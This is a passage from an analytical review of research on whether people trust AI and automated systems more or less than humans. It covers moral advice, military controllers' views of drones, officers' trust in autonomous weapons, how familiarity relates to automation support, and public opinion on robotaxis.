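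This explanation competes with those based on familiarity, control and responsibility. A machine still has no feelings when people have long experience with it, a supervisor can stop it, or its manufacturer pays for accidents. If its lack of a mind is what bothers people, the gap between humans and machines in moral decisions should persist under all three conditions, but shrink if a human makes the decision and the machine only advises.

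The explanation overlaps with responsibility, because people may feel that something incapable of guilt cannot really be responsible for harm. Making the manufacturer liable could help separate the two, because it would give people someone to hold responsible without changing what they think of the machine's mind.

People trusted an AI more than a novice at reading X-rays, and the AI's lack of a mind cannot explain this, since the novice has one. But the result does not refute Bigman and Gray, because deciding whether a bone is broken is not a moral decision. The drone simulation did involve a decision about whether to kill, which makes it look like a stronger counterexample, but the researchers had already settled the moral question by telling participants not to kill innocent people. The robot gave its opinion only on which symbol had been on the photograph, which is a question of fact.

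Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested advice on moral questions. They took 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers, and had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer them too. They randomly assigned 658 people to three groups and analysed responses from 642. Each person considered five dilemmas.

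| What participants saw | What they chose between | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | Which answer was more useful | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | Which answer was more useful | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing good advice reduces aversion to AI. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is consistent with that, but the question also changed. Someone can find an AI's answer more useful and still want to take a personal problem to a human, so the new wording may explain some of the rise, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge.

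The groups who read the answers can be compared more directly, because they answered the same question about the same texts. Naming the sources lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points, so people did mark advice down for coming from an AI, but not by much. If lacking a mind ruled machines out as moral advisers, the label should have lowered the AI's share far more. However, Bigman and Gray's claim is about machines that make moral decisions, and judging two pieces of writing is very different from letting a machine decide.

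### What separates the tasks

The largest attempt to explain why these findings differ is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors in *Psychological Bulletin*. It combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Lu and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task requires attention to the individual. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), fraud detection meets both conditions, while therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis do not.

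People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations where both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 elsewhere. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four possible combinations of the conditions. The table shows the average preference for AI in standard deviations, with eight outliers removed. Negative numbers mean that people preferred humans.

| | Little need for individual attention | Great need for individual attention |
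|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Capability alone was therefore not enough to make people prefer AI. Results also varied widely around the averages. Even where both conditions held, by the supplement's estimate, 80% of similar studies would find a preference between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find aversion. Lu and colleagues also classified tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but this did not predict when people would prefer AI.

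According to MIT Sloan, coders rather than participants rated capability and individual attention. The meta-analysis therefore shows that preferences vary with how the tasks look to outsiders, but not that each participant weighed capability and individual attention. It is also not independent of the older experiments, because it includes those by Dietvorst, Logg and Pearson and their colleagues.

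Preference for AI was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, and stronger in what people said than in what they did, which suggests that people do not always rely on machines more than they admit. Aversion was stronger in countries where more people use the internet, which counts against the idea that general experience of technology increases trust. But such countries differ in many other ways, and a comparison between countries is weak evidence of how experience changes an individual.

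A second meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and also found that capability is one of the main characteristics that affect whether people accept AI. But most of this research may be a poor guide to current AI assistants. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that studies of advice have mostly used fixed formats, such as a yes-or-no cue or a short written explanation. A conversation could help people notice that an assistant is incompetent, or help the assistant persuade them that it is competent.

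The need for individual attention can explain some preferences for humans. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people who were asked whose advice they would want on ten topics leaned towards AI only for technology and software, and most strongly towards humans for dating and relationships. This need does not explain the gap in air traffic control, since passengers hardly need a controller who understands them as individuals. Perceived capability explains that gap better, because respondents thought controllers were more capable than the AI.

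How capable a machine seems relative to a human also depends on which human is available. Participants in Logg and colleagues' studies mostly compared an algorithm with strangers who knew no more than they did, and they preferred the algorithm. Participants in Rieger and colleagues' research put an AI above a novice but below an expert. In aviation and surgery, the alternative to the machine is nearly always a trained professional, so people are most likely to trust the human more in the jobs where the stakes are highest, even if the stakes themselves have no effect.

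## Ground troops and drones: does experience with the aircraft build trust?

People can trust a drone less than a crewed aircraft even when a trained human makes the decisions in both. Two political scientists surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. Most preferred a pilot overhead to one flying a drone from a distant base, particularly when the enemy was close to friendly forces. Troops with more experience with drones were not clearly more willing to choose them.

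### Choosing who flies overhead

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes research with about 450 people between 2014 and early 2015. They included joint terminal attack controllers, who travel with ground units and have the authority to call in air strikes, and joint fires observers, who pass the controllers information about targets. The full study appeared in 2019 as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*.

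Respondents chose between crewed aircraft and drones in hypothetical missions that varied the risk to aircrew, ground troops, civilians and the mission itself (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*). Two articles by critics quote the main results. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost 90% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that 63% preferred one when ground troops and aircrew were both at high risk. The second result is more surprising because sending a drone would have spared the aircrew.

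In interviews, controllers talked more about pilots than about weapons. One said "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform." Controllers wanted a "warm fuzzy", a feeling of reassurance, which came from a pilot with "skin in the game" who flew low enough to be in danger too and whose main job was to support ground troops.

Many of these comments compared crewed aircraft with each other. Respondents named specific aircraft without being prompted more than 100 times on the survey. The A-10, a slow, low-flying plane that specialises in supporting ground troops, accounted for 48% of these mentions, while the F-16, a faster jet with many other roles, accounted for only 9%. Some respondents therefore wanted more than just a pilot on board.

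Macdonald and Schneider distinguished between confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, and trust, the willingness to use one for it. They could not find how much confidence is needed to create trust, perhaps because confidence in drones was still too low.

However, their survey measured preference rather than willingness. A controller who would choose a crewed aircraft over a drone may still be quite willing to use the drone when it is the only aircraft available.

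### Four tests of familiarity

Macdonald and Schneider expected that controllers who knew drones or their crews better would be more likely to choose drones. They tested this by comparing respondents in four ways.

| Experience | What it made respondents familiar with | Difference in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Served in Afghanistan or Iraq | Combat in general | Not significant |
| Had directed armed drones in combat | The aircraft | Not significant |
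| Used drones for an above-average share of missions (the average was 20%) | The aircraft | Slightly more preferred drones (p = 0.308) |
| Had above-average contact with drone crews | The crews | Twice as many preferred drones (p = 0.1146) |

Controllers rarely had contact with drone crews before a mission. They had met the crew face to face before 6% of drone missions, compared with 12% of missions with crewed aircraft. They had spoken by phone before 13% of drone missions and 30% of crewed missions.

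If experience made no difference, random samples would still show a gap at least this large about 31% of the time (p = 0.308). The result is therefore weak evidence that experience builds trust, but it is not evidence that experience has no effect. If few respondents had much drone experience, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Ruling out an effect large enough to matter would require a precise estimate, and the 2018 article gives neither a margin of error nor the group sizes.

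The result for contact with crews looks more promising because a doubling would be a large effect if real, but it was the strongest of four results. If no kind of experience mattered, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value this low about 39% of the time. Macdonald and Schneider also do not say what share of respondents preferred drones to begin with. If that share was small, most controllers who knew drone crews well would still have preferred crewed aircraft.

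All four results are harder to interpret because the researchers used a snowball sample, in which participants refer other people they know. Friends and colleagues tend to have similar views, so 450 such people provide less information than 450 people picked at random. The standard calculation does not account for this, so the p-values are probably too low. The sample may also differ from controllers in general, and a larger snowball sample would not fix that.

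Even a random sample could not show that contact caused the preference, because controllers who already liked drones may have made more effort to talk to drone crews. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some controllers to train with drone crews and then asking all the controllers which aircraft they would choose.

### Were the controllers simply inexperienced?

Askonas and Howard thought the preference most likely came from unfamiliarity. Howard had directed both crewed aircraft and drones as a controller with US Marines in Iraq. They pointed out that few controllers outside special operations could have worked with armed drones before about 2010, and that the Marines still had none of their own to train with. In their experience, controllers who worked with drone crews came to trust them.

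Macdonald and Schneider replied with the four tests above. These weaken the objection but do not refute it, because even with an average of 20% of missions, many people could have hardly used drones. For security reasons, the researchers also did not ask who belonged to special operations units, so they could not examine the most experienced group separately.

Askonas and Howard also argued that the controllers' fears did not match the record. They knew of only one case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone had hit American troops by mistake, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. They acknowledged that there were more crewed aircraft, so these totals do not show which type was safer per strike. Macdonald and Schneider answered that they had studied why controllers held their views, not whether those views were correct.

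Controllers said in interviews that they would rather have one crewed A-10 than ten remotely piloted ones. In another objection, Askonas and Howard attributed this to affection for a famous plane, and compared it to a cavalryman in 1913 choosing one horse over ten cars. But both options were A-10s, so affection for the plane alone cannot explain the choice.

Even in the same plane, a remote pilot might do the job worse than one in the cockpit. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the "soda straw" problem, in which drone pilots see sharp video of a small area but lack the wide view from a cockpit. That could lead to mistakes in a confusing battle near friendly troops. CNAS argues that better drones could solve many of the controllers' concerns, whereas Schneider and Macdonald had written that better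 drones would not solve the problem. The A-10 question cannot settle this, because a remotely piloted A-10 might have the same narrow view.

### What controllers did in combat

Anderson and colleagues, officers who include senior pilots of Predator and Reaper drones, argued that controllers would not have used drones so often if they had not trusted them. In the battle against Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, over 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning close enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk of injury. Some strikes hit targets within 25 metres of friendly forces. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers carried out about 40% of all coalition air strikes.

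The controllers who called in these strikes were willing to use drones, so they trusted them by Macdonald and Schneider's definition. But the figures show only how many drone strikes were danger close, not which aircraft controllers preferred for such strikes. Testing the survey's claim about that preference would require knowing how often controllers chose a drone when a suitable crewed aircraft was also available.

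Counts of all strikes are even less informative. Predators and Reapers flew a third of the US Air Force's sorties in the region but carried out only about 7% of its strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) reports a similar difference for Britain. British Reapers carried out 398 strikes in 2,423 missions over Iraq and Syria, while British crewed jets struck on 1,238 of 2,979 missions. These differences need not reflect distrust, since drones also did a great deal of surveillance. Anderson and colleagues found that drones helped with 81% of American strikes, often by finding the target for another aircraft.

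Controllers also had practical reasons to choose one aircraft over another. The Reaper's Hellfire missile has a smaller blast than the bombs fighter jets usually carry, so it is better suited to hitting someone in an alley near friendly troops. A controller could choose the Reaper for its missile even if he or she would prefer to have the pilot overhead.

Anderson and colleagues made two other criticisms of the sample. Joint fires observers cannot direct strikes, so their preferences may not reflect those of the people who do. Roughly half of the Marine Corps' controllers were aircrew from crewed planes, who might favour their own kind of aircraft.

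The survey is also old. Macdonald and Schneider had already called it a "snapshot" and accepted that attitudes might have changed. It ended early in the campaign against Islamic State, during which drone crews gained extensive experience supporting ground troops. Earlier crews had trained much less. According to Anderson and colleagues, Air Force Predators had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighters since 2001. Some of the controllers' preference for crewed aircraft may therefore have been justified when they expressed it.

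Introducing Schneider and Macdonald's 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, the Hoover Institution says the Predator and Reaper are an outdated picture of drone warfare because cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles now dominate the battlefields in Ukraine, Israel and Iran.

### Distance and shared danger

The study's most important limit as evidence about autonomous systems is that humans flew these drones. With both drones and crewed aircraft, a controller spoke by radio to a person, who decided whether to fire. Anderson and colleagues therefore called this teamwork between humans, and questioned whether it could show how troops would respond to machines that make their own decisions.

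The lack of a human in control therefore cannot explain the preference, unless controllers forgot that the drone had a pilot. Most knew it had one, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article in which Schneider and Macdonald first presented their findings. But some described drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops below. "Don't call me a drone," said one drone crew member quoted by the U.S. Air Force, who objected to this kind of image.

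Responsibility does not explain it well either. Both pilots belong to the armed forces and can face an investigation if they kill friendly troops. But the drone pilot does not share the physical danger. MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014) quotes two writers who had come to appreciate the work of drone teams but "never once prayed that they be brave", since a crew whose drone was lost would lose only an expensive piece of equipment.

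Troops may see shared danger as a sign that the pilot will do everything possible to protect them, but the danger could also make a pilot less willing to help. One controller told Schneider and Macdonald that frightened aircrews "won't come", and Askonas and Howard replied that this was a reason to prefer drones, whose pilots can ignore the danger to the aircraft.

Physical distance does not necessarily make drone crews indifferent. E-International Relations' *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* cites research in which Predator and Reaper crews experienced psychological effects as if they had been much closer to the fighting. The controllers may therefore have been wrong to see drone pilots as detached, but that belief could still reduce their trust.

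The survey cannot separate the effect of shared danger from the effect of having someone on board. A better test would compare a crewed plane flying too high for the enemy to reach with a drone whose pilot is at a base under attack. If shared danger is what matters, troops should prefer the drone.

### Officers and autonomous weapons

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers about weapons that can act without a pilot. The officers were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the country's future generals and admirals. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) explains that each officer rated their trust in nine fictional AI systems. He randomly varied nine features of the systems, including their purpose, their precision, the number of civilians they killed and how much control humans kept, to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

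On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with humans. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control.

Other features mattered at least as much. Trust was about 0.3 points lower when a system caused the most civilian deaths than when it caused the fewest, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. This difference is partly due to the wide range of deaths in the scenarios, from at most two to more than a thousand. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 points compared with no regulation, roughly as much as keeping some human control.

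The effect of regulation fits the idea that people want someone to answer for failures, but it could also arise because rules can make a weapon safer to use. One officer directly linked control to responsibility, wanting more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". The experiment varied human control without separately varying who would answer for a mistake, so it cannot show which of the two the officers cared about. Because it compared AI systems only with each other, it also does not measure a trust gap between machines and human operators.

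Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets, who trusted the systems more than the senior officers did. The cadets were also more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission (Lushenko, 2024, *Trust but verify*). Lushenko describes them as digital natives, which suggests that familiarity with technology increased their trust. But they also had far less military experience, and people who have never seen a strike go wrong may worry less about accuracy.

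In a separate experiment, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) varied whether AI made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. Officers were most supportive of AI that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, but they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. They may have felt obliged to accept such weapons because they expected future wars to require them. Officers with more education also trusted AI less, although general education is not experience with AI.

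### Advice from an AI or a human analyst

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

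The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but about equally often for AI and human advisers. The civilians' responses did not differ significantly by testing or by type of adviser. The cadets also knew more about AI than the civilians, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped them judge when to rely on it.

Other differences between the groups could explain much of this. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar to the public. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to ignore any adviser who disagreed with them.

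The cadets' lack of preference for a human is consistent with the controllers' preference for a pilot overhead. Ground controllers wanted a pilot who shared the risk. The cadets kept the final decision and faced no danger, and neither adviser was at risk, so the human analyst did not have that advantage.

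## Cars, surgery, weapons and cyber defence: knowing the technology versus knowing the task

Americans who already use AI are somewhat more likely to support autonomous cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not autonomous weapons. It is much less clear whether doing a task themselves makes people reluctant to hand it to a machine. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) tested both ideas in *Adopting AI*. The colleagues included Macdonald and Schneider, whose survey of ground troops had found no clear effect of experience with drones.

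### Four technologies and an index of AI experience

Horowitz and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in autumn 2018 and a different 1,000 in autumn 2020. They asked people to imagine that each technology needed little or no human input and to rate their support for this on a four-point scale. The questions did not mention a human operator doing the same job, so they measure support for automation rather than a trust gap.

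In 2020 the researchers also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 5. People got one point each for using AI at home, using it at work, and using AI-based systems such as Netflix to choose music or films. They could get two more points by answering knowledge questions, such as which of four statistical methods was not an example of supervised learning.

| Technology | Support in 2018 | Support in 2020 | Change in support per point on the AI index, 2020 |
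|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 58% | 47% | +0.06 |
| Vehicles | 48% | 50% | +0.09 |
| Surgery | 45% | 38% | +0.10 |
| Weapons | 41% | 31% | −0.01 (not significant) |

The percentages come from *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2022), in which the same researchers found that the pandemic had, for the most part, not made people keener on machines that reduce human contact.

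Horowitz and colleagues (2023) write that moving from a low to a high level of AI knowledge raised support by 9% for vehicles, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defence. They appear to have misread their own regression. The figures match its coefficients (0.093, 0.100 and 0.061), which give the change in support, on a four-point scale, for a single step on the knowledge index. Moving from 0 to 5 on the index would add about 0.5 points for vehicles or surgery and 0.3 for cyber defence.

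However, only 46 of the 1,000 people scored 4 or 5, while 294 scored 0. Other differences between people mattered at least as much. Men's support for autonomous vehicles was 0.42 points higher than women's, equivalent to more than four steps on the index.

The result for weapons is more informative than the drone survey's inconclusive results because its standard error is small enough to make an effect as large as the one for vehicles or surgery unlikely. Horowitz and colleagues had predicted that comfort with AI in daily life would not carry over to autonomous weapons, because people know these weapons from films and campaigns but will never use one.

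### Using AI or understanding it

When the researchers tested the parts of the index separately, people's use of AI predicted their support, but correct answers to the knowledge questions did not. People who used AI at home or work were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and surgery, and so were people who used it to choose music or films.

The questions about use may partly measure awareness, because someone who watches Netflix without realising that it uses AI would answer no. Using AI may also make people like it, but people who like AI presumably use it more, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects.

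The knowledge questions were a weak test. Horowitz and colleagues suspect they were too hard, and with four options each, many correct answers must have been guesses. Still, people who answered more of them correctly were significantly less supportive of autonomous weapons (coefficient −0.14). Use at home or work was weakly associated with more support (+0.09). The overall index may therefore show no effect for weapons because it combines knowledge and use, which have opposite associations with support.

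This could also explain why AI experience predicted support for autonomous weapons in 2018, a result that otherwise looks inconsistent. That year's experience index counted only use at home and work and had no knowledge questions.

*Who's Most Receptive to AI?*, from the marketing research institute MSI, reports that initial acceptance of AI products may be greater among the least knowledgeable, who are in awe of the technology's "magic". This need not conflict with the American surveys, since people can use AI every day without knowing much about how it works. If use and understanding have different effects, "familiarity with AI" is probably too broad a term.

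### The delegation hypothesis

Horowitz and colleagues also proposed that people accept a machine more easily if they already leave the task to someone else. A regular taxi passenger only has to decide whether to trust the software, while a driver must also give up the wheel. On this view, experience of doing a task makes people resist automation because they would lose personal control.

The first test compared people who had used ride-sharing apps such as Uber before the pandemic with people who had not. Among the 564 who had never used them, 42% supported autonomous vehicles. Among users, support ranged from 62% to 67%, depending on how often they used the apps. Support did not rise steadily with use, but only 46 people used the apps at least a few times a week.

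This large difference remained when the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, race, party, urban living and experience with AI. But ride-sharing users may also like new technology more or have more money, and the regression controlled for neither. If either explains the difference, these users should also be keener on autonomous machines unrelated to driving.

The table shows how support on the four-point scale changed with each step up in ride-sharing frequency, from "never" to "almost every day or more", and with having a driving licence.

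| Technology | Each step up in ride-sharing | Having a driving licence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | +0.19 | −0.10 |
| Surgery | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Weapons | +0.15 | −0.17 |
| Cyber defence | +0.09 | −0.16 |

Ride-sharing predicted support for autonomous weapons almost as well as support for autonomous vehicles, although it involves delegating driving, not the use of weapons. Its average association with support for autonomous surgery, weapons and cyber defence is 0.11, compared with 0.19 for vehicles, so perhaps 0.08 of the vehicle figure is specific to driving. Even that 0.08 might reflect something else about people who use ride-sharing, such as living without a car.

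A survey of 690 American local officials, also from 2020, is more favourable to the hypothesis. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) found that frequent ride-sharing users were 23.5% more supportive of autonomous vehicles, but that ride-sharing did not significantly predict support for any of nine other uses of AI, including military force. Only about 400 to 450 officials answered each of those nine questions, so the survey could have missed modest effects. Still, the survey suggests that delegation may explain part of the ride-sharing result.

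Driving licences provide a more direct test of whether doing a task makes people resist automating it. The 123 people without a licence were slightly more supportive of autonomous vehicles than licence holders (2.52 against 2.37), but the difference was not statistically significant. The licence figures in the table are not significant at the 5% level either, and they are larger for weapons and cyber defence than for vehicles. One would expect the opposite if driving made people protective of driving in particular.

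The third test did not support the hypothesis. Horowitz and colleagues expected more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles, because almost everyone who needs an operation already leaves it to a surgeon, while most adults drive themselves. They found no significant difference among people who had not used ride-sharing, and the local officials preferred autonomous vehicles.

Horowitz and colleagues suggest that surgery is the wrong kind of delegation. A passenger chooses to let someone else drive and can change their mind during the trip, whereas a patient has no real alternative and may be unconscious. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It also changes the hypothesis from one about whether people have handed the task over before to one about whether they can take control back.

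Having had surgery does not seem to make people more favourable to surgical robots. In October 2020, Shen, Xie and colleagues, in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, asked 1,221 Americans about robots that a surgeon controls, robots that guide a surgeon and robots that operate alone. Respondents liked the last kind least, and those who had undergone surgery were no more favourable to any of the three. However, answers to the questions meant to measure attitudes were not very consistent with one another, so the survey could have missed a small difference.

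*Adopting AI: How familiarity breeds both trust and contempt* provides reasonable evidence for the trust, at least for people who use AI, but poor evidence for the contempt. None of its three tests shows that people resist automation because they know how to do the task. Comparing cars with surgery could not show this cleanly anyway, because the two differ in much more than who normally does the work. A better test would compare people who do a job with similar people who depend on it, such as surgeons with other hospital staff.

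### Supporting a technology without wanting to use it

People are often more willing to support a technology than to use it. In 2020, average support for autonomous vehicles was 2.41 out of 4, while willingness to ride in one was 2.19. Among people who had never used ride-sharing, 42% supported the vehicles and 32% said they would ride in one.

The survey of local officials shows how many individuals have such a gap, which averages like these do not. About 51% gave matching answers about support and use, 39% supported autonomous vehicles more than they wanted to ride in them, and 10% were the other way round.

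Horowitz and Kahn offer two interpretations. Willingness to ride may show what people really think, in which case policy questions overstate support. Or officials may be trying to keep an open mind as regulators while remaining nervous as passengers. A simpler possibility is that many people have good reason to answer the two questions differently. Someone who enjoys driving may not want to ride in an autonomous car but still support the technology because it would help people who cannot drive.

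The evidence on surgery is unreliable. Horowitz and colleagues report that people were less willing to undergo autonomous surgery than to support it, but the questionnaire printed with their article contains no question about undergoing surgery. They also say that willingness fell between 2018 and 2020, but the averages they give rose from 2.08 to 2.32. For autonomous weapons, by contrast, average support in 2020 was higher for using them (2.31) than for developing them (2.03). But the question about use specified a mission of high importance to national security, which is a reason to approve of almost any weapon, and it did not ask respondents to put themselves at risk.

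People can support a machine's development without trusting it. *The trust paradox of AI* (Dolan, 2023) describes research in which people supported the use of AI technologies, particularly in police surveillance, more than they trusted them. Belief that the technology worked and fear of missing out helped explain this difference. A poll showing that half the public supports autonomous cars is therefore not evidence that half trusts them.

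### How reliance changes with knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured reliance rather than support. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst, much the same task that West Point cadets did later. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten attempts, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each partly or fully obscured plane. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers made right or wrong at random.

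Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, and people who knew a little to rely on it too much. The second prediction draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand something. They expected people who knew a lot to recognise AI's limits and fall between the other two groups.

The researchers scored people from 0 to 1 on an index that combined what they had heard about AI, their experience of using it or of programming, and their score on a short quiz. At the bottom of the index, people switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. This rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Random advice should contradict a person's first answer about half the time, so people at these three levels followed very roughly 40%, 50% and 30% of the advice that disagreed with them.

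The evidence for the rise is better than the evidence for the fall. The curve comes from a regression in which the log-odds of switching depend on the index score *x* as follows:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

The curve peaks at *x* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. More than three-quarters of participants scored below that, so for most of them the model predicts that reliance on AI rises with background. The figure of 16% appears to be a prediction for someone with a score of 1, but the highest actual score was 0.86. At that score, the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom of the scale. The unadjusted averages also rose and then fell, with a peak closer to the average score of 0.23, so the bend is probably real, although the estimates at high scores are based on few people.

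Switching less often also does not mean relying on AI more wisely. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and the advice was no better, so there was no obviously correct amount of switching. Horowitz and Kahn have more relevant evidence for people who did badly in the practice rounds. When these people's switches changed whether the answer was right, the change was an improvement only about half the time among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% of the time among those with the most. This suggests that those with the most background were better at telling good advice from bad.

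However, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, and warn that over-reliance on automation can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. People in such jobs also have to stay alert for hours, which ten short rounds of aircraft identification do not require.

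The bend helps explain why studies of familiarity disagree. Familiarity might appear to increase reliance in a study of beginners and to reduce it in a study of specialists. Horowitz and colleagues fitted a straight line to their American survey data, so their analysis could not have revealed a bend, and almost nobody in the survey scored at the top of their index.

The experiment also fits the X-ray research, in which people trusted an AI less than an expert but more than a novice. Participants switched more often on a human's advice than on an AI's when Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but the reverse was true when they described the adviser as still in testing and training.

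### Newer opinions

All these opinions were collected between 2018 and 2023, most before ChatGPT. In 2020, nearly a third of Americans scored 0 on the AI index. By 2026, most had used a major AI tool, so a question about using AI at home no longer identifies the same kind of person. People have also had working robotaxis to consider when forming views of self-driving cars.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous weapons, which destroy enemy units without human intervention, were the least popular use in every country, although average support fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

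Believing that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support, even for that system. It was about four times as strongly related to support as moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI may shape opinion about military AI. But their survey measured people's opinions of AI, not how much they used it, so it does not overturn the earlier finding that AI experience made little difference to support for weapons.

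American polls give different levels of support depending on the question.

- In 2025, Gallup found that 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first.
- In February 2026, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% would research them but not deploy them.
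- In March 2026, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 29% would ever let AI weapons decide on their own to take a life, and 57% would not.

The 2020 figure of 31% falls within this range, but the wording varies too much to say whether opinion has changed.

In medicine, acceptance has fallen while use has grown. *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* (Becker's, 2026) describes an Ohio State University survey in which 42% of Americans were open to AI being part of their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. If using AI reliably made people more accepting of it, acceptance should have risen with use. The figures do not show that use caused the fall, because the people who became less open may not be the ones who use AI.

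Greater accuracy may not be enough to persuade people to rely on AI alone. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than humans. 81% wanted both, 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. Some may have wanted a person in charge, while others may have thought two readers would catch more mistakes than one.

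## Robotaxis and driverless trains: trust as a technology becomes common

The spread of robotaxis (driverless taxis, such as Waymo's) lets researchers study familiarity with a particular system rather than with AI in general. Americans who have ridden in a self-driving car are more than three times as likely as other Americans to say they would be comfortable riding alone in one. But people who already trusted the cars were probably the most likely to choose to ride in them.

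### Opinion in 2026

Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, a November 2026 survey in which 73% of them were uneasy about driverless cars. Safety may not be their main worry. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that they fear job losses most. Someone who worries about taxi drivers' livelihoods may dislike robotaxis while being quite confident that they drive well. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable about the cars too, but they tend to believe that such cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

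In a February survey by the Pew Research Center, 71% of 5,119 American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). UPI's *Gallup* reports that about a third of Americans expect driverless cars to be common within five years, but only 19% would own or lease one.

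By October, Americans seemed to be warming to self-driving cars, though many were not ready to give up control completely (Broderick, 2026, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*). YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Trust and reliance can evidently move in opposite directions, as they did for the graduate students who used AI more than they consulted their teaching assistants but trusted it less.

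In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries, in which 57% of people were uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5–7% of the variation in attitudes to AI and robots.

Most of these questions mention only the machine, so they do not measure a trust gap. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between a taxi with a human driver and a driverless one that was equally cheap and convenient; 85% chose the human driver and 6% the driverless taxi. Wilson (2026) reports in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* that Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars in their city, but only with a human driver behind the wheel. That driver could stop the car and be held responsible for a crash, so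 the Toronto result fits either explanation.

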